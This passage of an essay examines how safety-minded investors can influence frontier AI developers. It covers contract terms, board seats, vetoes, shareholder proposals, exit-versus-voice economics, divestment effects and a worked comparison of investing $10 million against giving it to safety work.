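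Safety terms are more realistic in a start-up that is raising tens of millions, where one investor can lead the round. The investor should settle the terms before paying and check who can change them later. Venture contracts usually let the holders of a majority of the investors' shares waive a right for all of them, so an early investor who expects dilution needs a clause requiring their written consent to any change in the safety terms.

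A safety-minded investor should ask for the right to choose a director and that director's successors. This would have helped Open Philanthropy at OpenAI, where its influence depended on the other directors' goodwill once Karnofsky left. A company can weaken the right without breaking the contract by adding directors, giving the founder extra votes or moving decisions to a committee that the investor's director doesn't sit on, so the investor should also ask for a place on whichever committee handles safety. Many contracts cancel the right when the stake falls below a set percentage or the company lists. Tying the seat to the number of shares the investor keeps is safer, because dilution doesn't reduce that number.

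Consent rights let investors block named decisions. Tallinn had no known right to block the sale of DeepMind or attach conditions to it. An investor could ask for a veto over a sale, a change to the company's stated purpose, or any weakening of its rules on releasing dangerous models. But preferred shareholders usually vote as one group, so later investors can waive the veto. Suppose an investor buys 10 million of the 50 million preferred shares in the first round, and the company later sells 150 million more to others. The investor's share of the vote falls from 20% to 5%, and the new shareholders hold the other 75% needed to outvote the first round. A separate vote for the first round's shares prevents this. The wording also needs to cover mergers, because Delaware courts have let companies use a merger to eliminate preferred shareholders' rights when the charter protected those rights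 only against amendment. Founders will resist any veto that one person can use to extract concessions, so they are more likely to accept a short list of decisions.

OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT from social media, and information rights would have given them earlier notice. An investor can ask for the results of tests for dangerous abilities, prompt reports of serious incidents, and the right to send in an independent auditor. The company can still decide what counts as serious, or withhold documents from an investor who also owns part of a rival. Confidentiality clauses are a worse problem because they may stop an investor who learns of a danger from warning anyone, so the contract should allow reports to regulators. Information rights usually end when a company goes public, because securities law restricts what it can tell one shareholder privately.

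Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because the pledge was only company policy. Google similarly rewrote its AI principles in 2025 and removed a promise not to build weapons and certain surveillance tools (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). A promise in a contract with shareholders is harder to drop, and since 2024 Delaware law has expressly allowed companies to promise shareholders that they will not take particular steps. The promise should be one that an outsider can check, such as "no release until this named laboratory has tested the model", because a promise of "adequate safeguards" lets the company decide what is adequate. Courts usually award money for a broken contract, but breaking a safety promise may raise the share price, leaving the investor with no loss to claim. The contract should therefore let the investor ask a judge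 to stop a release and require enough notice to get to court. Even then, if the company runs short of cash, its next investor may refuse to put in money unless the earlier ones waive the promise.

Limits on resale would have mattered when FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares to whoever would pay. The investor could agree to offer the shares to a named charity before selling to anyone else, or agree that the shares lose their special rights if anyone else owns them. Such limits lower the resale price, so an investor who needs cash will want to escape them, and a bankruptcy judge, whose job is to repay creditors, may not enforce them. A charity can own the shares from the start, which protects them from the investor's creditors and heirs, but then its trustees have to be reliable.

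DeepMind's investors needed rights that survived the sale of the company. They would have had to make the buyer sign a separate agreement that an independent body could enforce, because a buyer that owns the company controls both sides of any promise between the two. Early investors also have to refuse a drag-along clause, or limit it to sales that come with such an agreement. They also need to know about a breach in time to act on it, since Musk sued OpenAI too late. An annual report on compliance would at least show a former shareholder when to sue.

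Investors should ask for a sunset clause on the founders' special votes, meaning a date or event that ends them. People whom everyone trusted at the start would then have to win approval again after, say, seven years. Anthropic's founders keep their special votes until at least five of the seven have gone. Safety terms, however, should survive listing and dilution, which usually end them just as the company becomes powerful. Shareholders can rewrite both kinds of term. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' 50.1% of votes. Investors who had bought in without founder control therefore had to decide whether to accept it.

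### Large private developers

In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, $10 million would have bought about 0.003% of it. Many people who invest on that scale are not on the company's list of shareholders because they buy into a special purpose vehicle, a company that pools money to buy a single stake. The vehicle's manager holds whatever votes come with the shares.

Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, according to thezvi, so a $10 million investment would add less than one ten-thousandth to that. An investment this small doesn't speed up the company much or steer it, so it is a purely financial decision. A cloud provider, chipmaker or sovereign wealth fund could demand outside audits as a condition of a multi-billion-dollar deal. A smaller investor's best hope is to persuade one of them to do so.

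### Listed companies

Anyone can now buy Anthropic's Class A shares. Ordinary shareholders can press a listed company by putting a proposal to a vote, talking to its managers (which investors call engagement), or selling their shares.

Rule 14a-8, the American rule on shareholder proposals, lets someone who has held $25,000 of voting shares for a year, or $2,000 for three years, ask the company to put a proposal to its annual meeting. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on the day it listed must wait until at least November 2027. Most proposals are requests that the board can ignore even if they pass, and at Anthropic they cannot pass if the founders oppose them.

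The rule may not last. In November 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, largely stopped ruling on whether companies could leave proposals off the ballot. *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports that Apple's 2026 ballot had no AI proposal for the first time since 2023. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule, arguing that the agency had never had the authority to make it. State law and each company's own rules would then decide who can propose what, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8*. Some shareholders are trying to secure the right to make proposals through agreements with companies. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) reports that Microsoft settled with one campaign group and promised to keep accepting proposals through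 2027.

Engagement depends on managers agreeing to talk. In April 2026, 42 organisations and 14 individuals who together managed $1.15 trillion asked to meet Alphabet about governments' use of its cloud and AI services. CNA's *Alphabet investors push for safeguards on use of its cloud, AI tech* reported that one of them complained that Alphabet had refused to engage. They owned only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, later backed their resolution. The group still expected to lose the vote but hoped the pressure would lead to a review.

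Such pressure sometimes works on smaller companies. The Québec shareholder group MÉDAC asked 14 Canadian companies to sign the government's voluntary code of conduct on AI. MÉDAC lost nine shareholder votes but withdrew some other proposals after talking to the companies, according to BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026). Voluntary net-zero promises are a closer parallel to AI safety pledges. An investor group tried to hold Canada's banks and largest polluters to theirs and concluded that "this approach only works at the margins", Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

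### Does voting work better than selling?

Economists call voting and engagement "voice", and selling or refusing to buy "exit". Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020), in *Exit vs. Voice*, compared them in a mathematical model of companies that can choose clean or polluting technology. Some of the model's investors care at least a little about other people. Each votes as if their own vote will decide the matter, and supports the clean technology if

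λ × (H − C) > s × C

Here H is the harm avoided, C is the cost to the company, s is the fraction of the company the shareholder owns, and λ is the weight they put on everyone's welfare. Suppose holding back a dangerous AI model would cost its developer $4 billion and spare the world $10 billion of harm, and λ is 0.01. The left side is then $60 million. A shareholder who owns 0.001% of the company would lose $40,000 and vote to hold the model back, while one who owns 10% would lose $400 million and vote to release it.

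Small shareholders with varied investments therefore have better incentives than large owners or managers with share options. If most investors care even slightly, voting leads to the best outcome for society. But voting can't work this way where one person controls the votes. The economists gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook, and Anthropic's founders together hold a similar majority.

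In the same model, if 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies become clean, because the lower price attracts buyers who don't care about pollution. If investors care about others as much as people do in experiments, nobody sells unless the pollution is extremely harmful. But *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) finds that selling works better than voice when most investors are purely selfish, though neither generally gives the best result. Which case fits an AI developer depends on its shareholders, and those who bought Anthropic shares for rapid growth may be closer to selfish.

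Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated how much selling matters in the real stock market. Selling can hurt a company by lowering its share price, which raises its cost of capital, the return that investors demand for funding it. The effect depends on how much money avoids the shares, how much of the market those shares make up, and how closely they move with the rest. A textbook model of risk and return gives an approximate formula with the same three ingredients:

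rise in cost of capital = P × φ ÷ (1 − φ) × d × (1 − ρ²)

P is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, φ the fraction of money that avoids the shares, d their part of the market, and ρ the correlation between them and the other shares. Berk and van Binsbergen put φ at under 2% and d at about a quarter, and found that ρ is very high. Their result was a rise of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points, so a company that had to earn 10% on a new project would now have to earn 10.0044%. In the formula, a P of 6% and a ρ of 0.925 would reproduce their figure:

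600 basis points × 0.0204 × 0.25 × 0.144 = 0.44 basis points

If 80% of the money avoided the shares, the same calculation would give about 86 basis points. That fits their conclusion that divestment needs more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that when companies entered or left the index that the largest social index fund follows, there was little effect on their share prices or cost of capital.

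They recommend buying voting power, or funding projects that nobody else will fund. The second recommendation is awkward for a safety-motivated investor in a frontier developer, because money that nobody else would have provided is the most likely to speed up AI. That recommendation suits independent testing and safety research much better.

### How AI proposals have fared

Shareholder support for AI proposals has fallen since early 2024. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, it averaged 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote. Across all companies and subjects, support for shareholder proposals averaged 27.9% in 2026 (Randall, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, 2026). Only about 7% of the proposals that came to a vote won a majority,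 and most of those concerned corporate governance (EIN Presswire, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026).

Founders' extra votes explain part of the gap. Founders control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. The last column below removes their votes, assuming they opposed every proposal. Shopify's figure is the proposer's estimate. The Microsoft and Apple results come from Sustainable Investor's *AI proposals ask tech giants to go beyond platitudes*.

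| Company and date | What the proposal asked for | Support | Support without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | report on the risks of generative AI | 21% | – |
| Apple, February 2024 | report on its use of AI | 37.5% | – |
| Amazon, 2026 | report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | 18.4% | – |
| Alphabet, 2026 | report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | 12.3% | about 26% |
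| Meta, 2026 | the same | 10.2% | about 26% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | formal AI oversight by the board's audit committee | 3.7% | about 8% |
| Shopify, 2026 | a responsible AI policy | about 14% | 26.7% |

The proposal on oversight at Alphabet came closest to the concerns of safety-motivated investors, and it did worst. Its supporters argued that writing AI oversight into a committee's charter would help avoid costly lawsuits and regulation, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in a database of shareholder resolutions. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone has identified a clear problem, and that some may have worried about overloading audit committees. None of the proposals in the table asked a company to hold back a dangerous model.

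The latest campaigns don't either. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* lists proposals for 2027 at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle about whether spending on AI will pay off. The group also asked three of the banks handling Anthropic's listing to postpone it, but it went ahead.

### Three ways to use $10 million

Suppose a donor has $10 million and can invest it in a start-up's first round, buy listed shares, or give it to safety work now. Let one unit be the good that $1 million of safety grants does today. All the numbers are assumptions, used to illustrate how the choice works.

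The start-up is raising $100 million at a valuation of $500 million, so the donor's $10 million buys 2%. The start-up has a 5% chance of becoming a frontier developer, in which case the stake will be diluted to 1% and worth $400 million in ten years. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. The average payout is $20 million, which counts as 10 units if money does half as much good in ten years as it does today. Listed shares that double in ten years also come to 10 units, as does giving the money away today. The money alone doesn't favour any of the three options, so the choice depends on the other four channels of influence and on the harm.

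If the start-up does reach the frontier, suppose that getting one major safety decision right is worth 1,000 units. Written rules with a 10% chance of achieving that are worth

0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 5 units

A director's vote, private conversation and displacement each get a 2% chance, which makes them worth 1 unit apiece.

That is the case when other investors would have filled the round. If nobody else would have paid, suppose the start-up would have begun ten months later, that a tenth of progress at the frontier would depend on it, and that the world loses 1,000 units for each month by which the frontier moves forward. The harm is then

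0.05 × 10 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50 units

A start-up with no other offers would also agree to more, so the table doubles the value of votes, conversation and rules in that case.

| Units of good | First round, others would have paid | First round, nobody else would have | Listed shares | Given away now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Votes | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
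| Written rules | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Money for safety work | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harm from faster AI | 0 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **−26** | **10** | **10** |

The 18 units are hard to get in practice, because a start-up with plenty of offers has little reason to accept strict rules or a demanding director. Without those, the total is 12 units, 2 more than giving the money away in grants would achieve. That advantage disappears if the investment brings the frontier forward by an average of an hour and a half. It also disappears if the start-up's chance of reaching the frontier is 2% instead of 5%, because the total then falls to about 5 units, half of what the grants would achieve.

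In the example, listed shares do as much good as grants because it assumes that the shares double in value and that money given later does half as much good. A donor who expects safety work to need far more money if AI progress speeds up could reasonably prefer the shares as a hedge. A donor who thinks the next two years matter most should give now.

### The case for not investing

Investing in a frontier AI company speeds up the development a safety-minded investor fears, unless others would have funded the company anyway, in which case the investment changes little. Strong safety terms could make up for this, but the companies most able to reach the frontier have the least need to accept them. Public officials can get stronger terms without investing, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did from OpenAI.

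Investing also has drawbacks that don't appear in the contract. A backer known for worrying about AI may attract cautious researchers to the company, as Open Philanthropy may have done at OpenAI. The backer also has a growing financial reason to think well of the company and becomes a less convincing critic, since opponents can point to the shares. In the voting model, a shareholder with most of their wealth in one developer tends to vote against costly precautions. Moskovitz and Tuna gave their shares away partly for such reasons.

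Investors can fairly reply that staying out leaves the company to people who care less about safety and gives up the chance to hear about problems early. That is a good reason to accept a board seat that comes with a nomination right and access to test results, but a weak reason to buy shares that carry neither.

Refusing to invest doesn't always have an effect. If a donor declines to buy Anthropic shares on Nasdaq, someone else will buy them at almost the same price. Refusing makes the most difference to a start-up with few other backers, which is also the company most likely to agree to all of an investor's safety terms.
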